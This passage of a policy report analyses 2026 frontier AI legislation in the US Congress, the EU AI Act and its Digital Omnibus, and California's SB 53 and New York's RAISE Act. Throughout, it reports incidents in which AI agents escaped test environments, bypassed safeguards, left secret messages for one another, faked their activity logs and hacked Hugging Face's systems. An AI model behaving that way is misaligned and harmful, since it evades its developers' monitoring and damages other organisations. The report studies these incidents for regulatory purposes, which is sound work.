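Unlike the other two bills, the draft also has a Republican sponsor, Maloy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Maloy stressed clear rules for companies and room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Jacobs cited a present danger as her reason for acting, saying that companies' models already "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Schiff returned to the older argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), writing, "We failed on social media (and still are)."

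Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress. The company conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The criticism shows how much expectations had risen. California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported a year earlier, gives the state no power to block a model, so a federal power to block one through a court would once have looked ambitious.

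Proposals are easy to strengthen while nobody has to vote on them. A House bill in 2027 would still have to pass the Senate and then go to a president who had called the danger a hoax. But his administration had begun to act without legislation. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and they say the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law.

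### The state legislators' letter

Some of the earliest AI legislators doubted that law could keep up with AI. In a letter on 4 September 2026, Bores, Scott Wiener and Daniel Didech, the Illinois representative behind the state's audit law, asked the leading AI companies to agree on a pace of development until safety research caught up. Andrew Gounardes of New York and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois also signed. The companies would negotiate the agreement jointly, and third parties would verify compliance.

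The legislators were responding to reports that OpenAI's agents had bypassed safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The letter called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all". OpenAI was also releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability the company classes as "critical".

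Wiener had written SB 53 partly to replace voluntary pledges with law. A year after it passed, he asked for another pledge, though one that outsiders would check. The signatories said that the pact would not replace legislation and that companies should act while governments tried to catch up. Their letter is weak evidence that laws had become harder to pass, since Illinois had just passed one. It is better evidence that the laws they had won were inadequate, because none of them lets a state slow AI development.

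### Easier to pass, but in time?

Hashim and colleagues admire the SAFE AI Act but think its biggest problem is time. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after passage. Only five months separated the announcement of Mythos from the release of GPT-6 Astra, so a bill can gain votes while falling further behind the technology.

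Congress has held very few votes on frontier safety, so there is little direct evidence on whether delay has made laws harder to pass. The best test would be to take a provision that sponsors proposed in 2023, such as the power to block a release, follow it through committee, both chambers and signature in 2027, and see how much of it survived. Opponents' reasons would also matter. If members who were open to licensing in 2023 now refused because of data centre jobs in their districts, that would be good evidence of entrenchment. If a strong bill passed with support from both parties, the claim that the political window closes would look wrong, at least over four years.

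Whether a law comes too late depends on what each of its duties can still prevent when it takes effect. Incident reporting is useful whenever it starts, but a duty to prevent theft cannot protect a model that someone has already copied. For a power to block releases, the most useful measurement would be how long a model that anyone can download takes to match the first dangerous model that a company keeps on its own computers. If that takes less than 18 months, standards like those in the SAFE AI Act could take effect after the capability they were meant to contain had become public.

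## Can the EU AI Act be changed as AI changes?

American frontier bills may come too late for some of the harms they address. The EU has had a law in force since August 2024, so its problem is keeping that law up to date. The Act's text mostly answers three of the five questions about its flexibility: who can change it, how fast, and in which direction. The other two are whether the Act can reach risks its drafters did not foresee and whether it gives officials the information they need to revise it. These were first tested in practice in 2026, when AI agents escaped from test environments.

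### Changing whom the Act covers

The European Commission's main tool for changing the Act is the delegated act. The Commission consults experts from the member states, drafts the change and sends it to Parliament and the Council. Either can veto it within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. A veto takes a majority of all members of Parliament, or a large majority of governments in the Council. If neither objects, the change becomes law, so the burden of organising falls on opponents rather than on supporters, as it would in ordinary legislation.

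The power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it at any time. These terms appear in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The Commission can use a delegated act to add uses to Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list covers eight areas, including education, employment and border control. A new use must fall within one of them and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. A companion chatbot for lonely adults would probably not qualify, however much harm it did, because it falls within none of the eight areas. The Commission can remove a use only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection.

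The Commission can also adopt a delegated act to change the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which models are presumed to pose systemic risk. It can raise or lower the number as training becomes more efficient, or supplement it with other indicators. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. The developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents.

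The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a wide reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Parliament and the Council cannot veto a designation, but the developer can challenge it in court or, after six months, ask for a reassessment.

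This partly addresses the California working group's concern about relying on computing power alone. But each designation covers a single model, and a developer may have replaced that model by the time officials finish assessing it.

Most of these powers let the Commission change whom the Act covers. Some also let it update paperwork requirements, such as the technical documentation that companies must keep. The Commission cannot use any of them to add a ban, raise the fines, narrow the research exemption or give frontier developers a new safety duty, all of which need a new law.

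The National Law Review (2026) calls the Digital Omnibus the first substantive amendment to the Act. This implies the Commission had not changed the threshold or the high-risk list by July 2026, and there is no clear sign that it has since. It had little reason to update the list quickly, because the duties for high-risk uses do not apply yet.

### Experts who can raise an alarm

The Act also created a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk, they can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission then decides what to do.

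The panel's alerts were supposed to fill the gap between August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began, and August 2026, when the Commission could start enforcing them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel during that year. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so nobody could have sent an alert for the first ten months.

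The panel has since become active, holding a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and self-improving AI. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated in November, mentions the meeting but no formal alert.

### Rules written outside the legislature

Independent experts drafted the code of practice for general-purpose models with comments from hundreds of organisations, and the AI Office can have it rewritten without a vote in Parliament. Companies can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show in another way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, which according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) commits them to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

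The Commission could previously approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. The Digital Omnibus removed that power, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and formal approval was not strictly necessary. The Commission must now publish its view of whether a code is adequate. The code is still easy to revise, but the Commission has lost one way to apply it to companies that refuse to sign.

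For high-risk systems, European standards bodies turn the Act's general requirements into technical specifications. A company that follows a standard endorsed by the Commission is legally presumed to comply. Standards can in principle change without a legislative vote, so they should be among the most adaptable parts of the system. But the standards bodies had not finished the first set when companies needed it, and this became one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

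### Reviews on a timetable

*Article 112* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the high-risk list or the list of banned practices needs amending, and to report its findings to Parliament and the Council. The Commission must also report by August 2028 on whether the high-risk list needs new areas and whether supervision works, and by August 2029 on the Act as a whole. It must repeat both reviews every four years.

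A review cannot change the Act unless the Commission proposes a law and both legislators pass it. The Commission can also propose changes without waiting for a review. It proposed the Digital Omnibus 15 months after the Act took effect. In the amending law, however, legislators mention the yearly review when explaining why they added two new bans.

| Lever | Who acts | Who can stop it | What it cannot touch | Used by December 2026? |
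|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the high-risk list | Commission | Parliament or Council | Uses outside the eight areas | Apparently not |
| Changing the compute threshold | Commission | Parliament or Council | What developers must do | Apparently not |
| Designating a model under Annex XIII | Commission | The courts | Other models | Unclear |
| Qualified alert | Scientific panel | Commission, by not acting on it | The rules themselves | None announced |
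| Code of practice | AI Office and outside experts | Companies, by not signing | Legal duties | Yes, since 2025 |
| Technical standards | Standards bodies | Commission, by not endorsing them | The Act's requirements | Late |
| Scheduled reviews | Commission | Legislators, by ignoring them | Anything, without a new law | Cited for two new bans |
| Amending law | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Either legislator | Only the EU's treaties | Yes, in 2026 |

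### The Digital Omnibus

The Act's duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but by late 2025 the standards were unfinished and the member states were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties.

Under the Commission's proposal, the duties would have begun 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than set final dates, according to *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS. Parliament and the Council dropped that condition and kept only the final dates. Companies can now plan for a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose between enforcing rules that companies do not know how to meet and postponing them again.

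| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that produces intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

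Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April 2026 but disagreed about how to treat regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) describes the publication as coming "at the very last minute".

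Amending the Act took just over eight months, compared with 39 for passing the original. The deadline helped, because without an agreement companies would have faced duties without the standards they needed to meet them. An amendment without a deadline would probably take longer, so eight months may be close to the fastest that the EU can change the Act's main provisions.

### Correction or retreat?

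Supporters of the Omnibus can present it as the kind of repair Collingridge recommended. Officials found that companies would face a heavier burden than legislators had expected, and the legislators adjusted the dates before companies had to bear it. They did not change the duties of frontier developers. They also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own corporate group's models.

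The two bans support this view best. Apps that create fake nude pictures of real people had spread since 2024, and the Commission could not have banned them by delegated act. The new rule covers apps made for that purpose, and also covers general image generators if such pictures are a foreseeable result and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. Legislators therefore tightened the law against a harm the original Act had not banned.

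Critics can point to the rest of the law. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had publicly asked for a two-year pause. Most of the other changes in the Omnibus lighten duties:

- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support it.
- Fewer components of products count as safety components, which can make a product high-risk.
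- AI in machinery moves out of most of the Act and into the law on machines, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028.
- The Commission gets a new power to adopt delegated acts, but only to limit the Act's duties where another product law already gives equal protection.

Late standards are a good reason to postpone a rule, but they do not explain why the duty to train staff was weakened. The high-risk rules had never applied, so legislators were responding to expected costs, as in Colorado. The public bodies that had fallen behind were partly responsible for those costs, and the people the rules were meant to protect will now wait longer.

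The delay also has a lasting effect, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can go on selling the same tool for years. Each month of postponement adds more products to this exempt group, and their makers will have a reason to defend the exemption. Software changes often, so many products will lose the exemption fairly soon. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

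The Omnibus looks more like loosening under pressure than its official explanation suggests, but companies didn't get everything they wanted. They asked for a two-year delay and got 16 months for the listed uses, and frontier developers got no delay. The Omnibus didn't test whether the EU could tighten the Act against serious opposition. A new duty on the largest AI developers would meet much more resistance than a rule against apps that digitally undress strangers, because hardly anyone will publicly defend those apps.

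### Agents that escaped their tests

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An implementing act setting out the procedures for evaluations and fines took effect eight days later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

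The first hard case came that summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had got out of a test environment and gained access to other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

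It is uncertain whether the Act covers what happened. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Lawyers who think the incidents fall outside the law reason as follows:

1. The Act is a product law, so its duties depend on a company supplying a product.
2. The companies were still testing the models and had not released them in the EU.
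3. An escape is not a release, because nobody decided to supply anything.
4. The companies therefore broke no duty under the Act, whatever other laws they may have broken.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report, he also said the Act's drafters never imagined agents escaping during tests.

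The Commission told Soares that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's "large pre-training run until its retirement". On that view, the duty already applied during the tests. But an unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower position: "We won't enforce in the testing phase" unless a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

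The narrower position is easier to defend politically, because it leaves ordinary research alone, but it has less support in the text. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for a planned trial outside the laboratory, and nobody planned these escapes. The broader position relies on the special duties for models with systemic risk, which would mean little if developers could ignore them until release. Yet the Act places those duties on "providers", which it defines by supply to the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have yet to agree on how the AI Office can use its powers before a developer releases a model.

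Even before the incidents, scholars had warned against reading the Act's research exceptions too broadly. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that some academic work could fall under the Act and that researchers outside the exceptions must meet all the usual obligations.

In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests and is studying the replies.

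### What the incidents revealed about correcting the Act

If the lawyers are right, the Commission cannot close the gap with a delegated act. Parliament and the Council would have to amend Article 2. At the speed of the Omnibus, a January 2027 proposal would become law around September. Or the Commission could enforce its own interpretation and defend it in court. That would be quicker to start, but the law would stay uncertain until the judges ruled, and they might rule against the Commission.

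Legislators had just had a chance to fix the problem. The Omnibus was still before Parliament in May 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from an earlier test. According to Soares, the Commission has since acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required on that incident. A prompt report might have reached officials before Parliament's final vote on 16 June. It might have changed nothing, because negotiators had already settled the text by 7 May, but legislators never had the chance to consider it. The Act's channel for the information needed to revise it failed in this case, and the Commission could not yet fine OpenAI because its powers to do so began in August.

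Some of the remedies are also poorly suited to the problem. Taking a model off the market does little if the company never put it there. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down one model and moved to another. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they can demand, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until its developer fixes the fault.

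Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but not enough political backing, money or expertise. Earlier in 2026, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the office adequate resources, without setting a number. In September a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce its safeguards, so the Commission was not then looking to change the law.

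### Neutral rules and specific ones

EU technology law usually aims to be neutral. Legislators regulate what a product does and leave the choice of technique to industry, hoping the law will outlast any particular technique. France, Germany and Italy appealed to this principle in 2023 when they opposed binding rules for foundation models. Legal scholars have since argued that specific rules for general-purpose models did more to future-proof the Act than strict neutrality would have.

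The events of 2026 support that finding. Nobody had deployed the escaped agents to screen job applicants or mark exams, so rules about specific uses would have given the AI Office no reason to contact their developers. The Office's requests for information are based on the duties for general-purpose models that negotiators added late in the Act's passage.

However, this comparison considers only a narrow kind of neutrality. A law could apply regardless of technique and place a duty on anyone who develops a system capable of causing a disaster. Such a law would not need a compute threshold, though companies would find it harder to tell whether it applied to them. Specific rules also need more upkeep. The threshold, the Annex XIII criteria and the code will stay current only if officials revise them, and the Commission has so far used its power to ask questions more than its power to change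 rules.

Leaving so much to officials and standards bodies also reduces democratic control. Parliament can veto a delegated act but cannot amend it, and voters have no direct say in what a standards committee decides. An adaptable law requires some loss of control, because otherwise every technical change would have to go through the full legislature.

The idea behind the testing dispute, that a company's duties begin when it supplies a product, came from ordinary product law. It works well for lifts and toasters, which can hurt few people outside the factory before they go on sale, but a frontier model can reach computers on another continent while it is still being tested. The negotiators wrote special rules for general-purpose models, but most of these still apply only once a company puts a model on the market, and only Parliament and the Council can change that.

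## Can the California and New York laws be changed as AI changes?

Only another statute can change the compute threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53, or the $500 million in annual revenue above which its heavier duties apply. New York adopted the same two figures when it amended the RAISE Act in March 2026. Even so, a spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, in September that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In the EU, the European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold itself, unless Parliament or the Council objects.

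### Who can move the threshold

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update three definitions in SB 53: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Under the enacted text, as AGORA reproduces it, the department should prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that developers can apply to themselves before they start training. If a federal law adopts its own definition, the department must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow. The state's register of agency reports lists a deadline every January through 2039 under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. As of August 2026, the entry showed no filing.

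California legislators had considered faster ways to update the law. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the bill's compute thresholds every year, but not its $100 million cost threshold. Earlier drafts of SB 53 gave the attorney general power to make rules on the definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that legislators replaced that power with advice from the department.

The change made updates slower. If the department recommends a new threshold in January 2027, a legislator could introduce a bill that passes by September and would normally take effect the following January. This ordinary process takes about a year, and it requires a legislator to take up the recommendation and the governor to sign the bill.

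Lawmakers gained a separation of powers. The attorney general brings the lawsuits under SB 53, so the earlier drafts would have let one official decide whom the law covered and then sue them. Californians elect their attorney general, which answers part of the objection, but a prosecutor who cut the revenue threshold from $500 million to $50 million could have put new duties on many smaller companies without a legislative vote. SB 1047 avoided this problem by giving the updates to an agency that did not bring the cases. Letting officials draft changes and elected bodies veto them, as the EU does, would have kept more of the speed and much of the accountability.

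### The threshold example

Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computing power to reach a given level of capability. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, a twenty-seventh as many. The real rate varies with the task and the period, and other rates give very different results.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Time to fall below the EU's 10^25 |
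|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 year |

At any of these rates, a new model as capable as one just above the American threshold today would fall outside both state laws almost immediately. The three-year figure shows how far below the threshold such a model would be by then, when more companies could afford to train one. The statutes slow this a little by counting the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. They do not count the computing a model uses to answer a question.

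Whether this is a fault depends on the danger. If stronger models have helped defenders fix the world's software by 2029, a model with today's hacking skill may do little harm. But a model that can help a novice make a pathogen would probably still be about as dangerous then. If the threefold rate holds, the legislature would have to cut the threshold to a twenty-seventh of its present level to keep covering such a model, and the lower threshold would also cover many models that pose no such danger.

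The department, however, must keep "frontier model" applying to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which suggests raising the threshold if companies keep training with more computing power. A rising threshold would spare smaller companies, as the legislature wanted, but the law would stop covering dangerous capabilities as they became cheap to develop. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier might one day need further legislation.

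The laws' threshold may already be too high to cover some dangerous models. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026, Kyla Guru, a cyber threats policy manager at Anthropic, said that one of the models involved in the company's incidents that summer was not a frontier model. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), she asked whether legislators should lower the threshold now that less capable models were also doing dangerous things.

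### What can change without a vote

The safety frameworks that large developers write for themselves are the most adaptable part of SB 53. A company reviews its framework every year, and it can also revise it within days to address a new danger, without asking anyone. It can loosen the framework just as easily, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. SB 53 would require a company to explain such a change but would not prevent it.

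California's Office of Emergency Services can make regulations only to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rules instead, and breaking them counts as breaking SB 53. If the federal rules become too weak, the office must withdraw the designation. California can therefore benefit from new federal rules without passing a bill. But the federal rules need not require any report to California, and SB 53 does not require developers to send the state a copy of their federal reports. New York has a similar clause but requires copies.

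Other clauses limit what people outside the companies can learn or do:

- **Redactions.** Developers can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security from what they publish. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Nobody has to approve the redactions.
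- **Confidential reports.** Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries, but it must make them anonymous and combine the cases, which may leave little detail when so few companies are reporting.
- **Local laws.** SB 53 overrides any city or county rule from 2025 onwards that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. California thus did to its cities roughly what the House had tried to do to the states, and without an end date. The practical loss is probably small, since few cities could supervise a frontier developer.

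Both acts also exclude falls in the value of shares from the damage they recognise. If an AI model caused a stock market crash, the trillions of dollars lost would not count towards the $1 billion threshold.

### An escape that injures no one

Suppose that an AI agent breaks out of its test environment, enters another company's computers and copies confidential data, but nobody is hurt. California requires a report only of a "critical safety incident", and the act recognises four kinds:

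1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

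The escape itself fits none of these. Nobody was injured, which rules out the categories on stolen weights and loss of control, and the harm was far below the threshold of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion. A developer would not even have to report an escaped agent that destroyed $900 million worth of data, provided nobody was hurt and the agent had not deceived the developer.

When there is no injury, only deception can trigger a mandatory report, and OpenAI's agents may have met that test. According to Mission Local, the research group METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like a deceptive technique for subverting monitoring. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so the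 exclusion does not cover its evaluation, although KQED reported that the law expressly excluded it. Whether the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe is a harder question, but there is a good argument that it did, since the agents had carried out a real cyberattack without human direction while hiding some of what they were doing.

State officials disagreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke before METR and another group, Redwood Research, published their findings late that month. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident, and nothing public suggests that the office reconsidered.

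So SB 53 doesn't require a report when an agent only escapes and injures no one. If the agent also deceived its developer, the law arguably does require one, but the developer is the first to decide whether it does.

The gap was foreseeable. Within a day of Newsom's signature, Winshell (2025) pointed out the law's harm requirement in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. SB 1047 had defined incidents more broadly, to include those that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for instance because a model acted without a user's request. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He was then running for Congress on his record, but the bill's wording supports his claim. Unlike much of the EU's AI Act, neither Californian text limits incident reporting to models the company has released.

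The state might still have learned of an escape from the confidential summaries that large developers must send to the Office of Emergency Services. These summaries cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the developer's models inside the company, and are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. However, a summary could arrive long after an incident, and a company might argue that testing a model doesn't count as using it.

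### New York's office

New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, but it created an office that may be able to work around that definition. The office will sit within the state's Department of Financial Services. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the office has not yet enforced anything.

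The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets the office make rules "as needed" to implement the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could plausibly use this power to require reports of escapes that injure no one. Developers might object that the legislature had already defined which incidents they must report, and a court would have to decide. California would need a new statute to make the same change.

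No clause lets the office change the 10^26 or $500 million thresholds, so New York's law will go out of date in the same way as California's. It is also unclear whether the office can require a company's safety framework to be adequate. Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, tried to fill that gap in May with the New York State Senate's Bill 10456 (2026). It would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year in light of new science, new incidents and gaps in the rules. The bill was still in committee when the Senate last printed it that month.

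New York's office must also report every year from January 2028 on incidents and recommend any updates to the act as a whole. California's Department of Technology must report a year earlier, but only on the three definitions of who and what the law covers. The state's Office of Emergency Services must summarise incidents but need not recommend anything. No Californian agency therefore has to assess whether the definition of an incident works, although that clause was the first to cause trouble.

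New York rewrote the statute itself quickly. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that legislators introduced the replacement in early January and finished passing it on 11 March. Hochul signed it on 27 March, 14 weeks after signing the original. But this was the chapter amendment she had already negotiated, and it cut the fines. So New York can move fast when the governor and the legislature already agree, but such agreement is rarer when the proposal would make a law stricter.

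### The first year of SB 53

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, six weeks after the law took effect. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, that it was confident it had complied. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the act basically lets a company adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice". Nolan reported that part of the dispute concerned unclear wording in OpenAI's plan, which the group thought the company should have clarified before the release. Because SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their own commitments, it gives them a reason to keep those commitments vague.

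The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. According to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme that month while investigating xAI over sexual images made without consent. He later announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but Mission Local did not say that it was based on SB 53. Apparently, no one has been penalised under the act so far.

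It is hard to tell how well companies are complying. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She also complained that the act left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about serious cyberattacks. Outside researchers could not supply the missing information. Mission Local reported that OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only events between 26 June and 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

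SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026, and an auditor with duties set by statute would have had less reason to accept such terms. The audits might not have prevented the attack, since the first ones could have come after it. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna still thought federal regulation would work better.

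On 21 August, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to frontier models in training or evaluation, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents and strengthen security throughout development. OpenAI proposed to define an incident as conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not an earlier escape, described by KQED, in which an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

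The request came ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year, and SB 53 apparently had not been amended as of early December. Legislators can take it up in 2027, when they will also have the first reports from the Department of Technology, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general.

In *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) argue that the choices California makes as it begins to apply SB 53, such as how detailed company frameworks must be, will shape how it manages risk "for years to come". This extends the early-window argument from passing a law to applying one. They call SB 53 a critical first step but want the state to receive enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. There is a good chance the state will consider their advice,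 since one of them now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

### Exposure to preemption

Both laws could lose force before anyone updates them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks they "could be prime targets" for federal lawsuits under President Trump's executive order. Congress could also override them, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. Through such a contract, an agency could in principle free a developer from a state duty without any new law. The RAISE Act has no such clause.

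Whether the states could still revise their rules would depend on the kind of federal law. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then preempting the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this plan "reverse federalism". Companies' duties might hardly change at first, but the states would lose the power to revise them. New York would lose more than California, because its office could otherwise add reporting duties without a new statute. Congress has not settled on one approach. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws on developing models, and the Senate bill under negotiation in September would override state AI laws. But according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three main frontier bills before Congress on 4 December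 would override stronger state laws.

The table sets the two laws beside SB 1047, which would have been easier to update than either.

| Question | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | A state agency for compute thresholds, the legislature for the rest | The legislature, with yearly advice on three definitions | The legislature, though an office can make rules and may add reporting duties |
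| How fast? | Yearly for compute thresholds | About a year by the ordinary route | No set timetable for rules; under 15 weeks for the agreed rewrite of 2026 |
| In which direction? | Either | Either by statute; companies can loosen their own frameworks | The same, but the office can add reporting duties |
| Can it reach unforeseen risks? | Partly, because incidents included events that raised the risk of critical harm | Rarely, without injury, catastrophe or deception | Possibly, through new reporting rules |
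| Does it produce information? | Yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours | Company frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and state summaries from 2027 | Company frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours and recommended amendments from 2028 |
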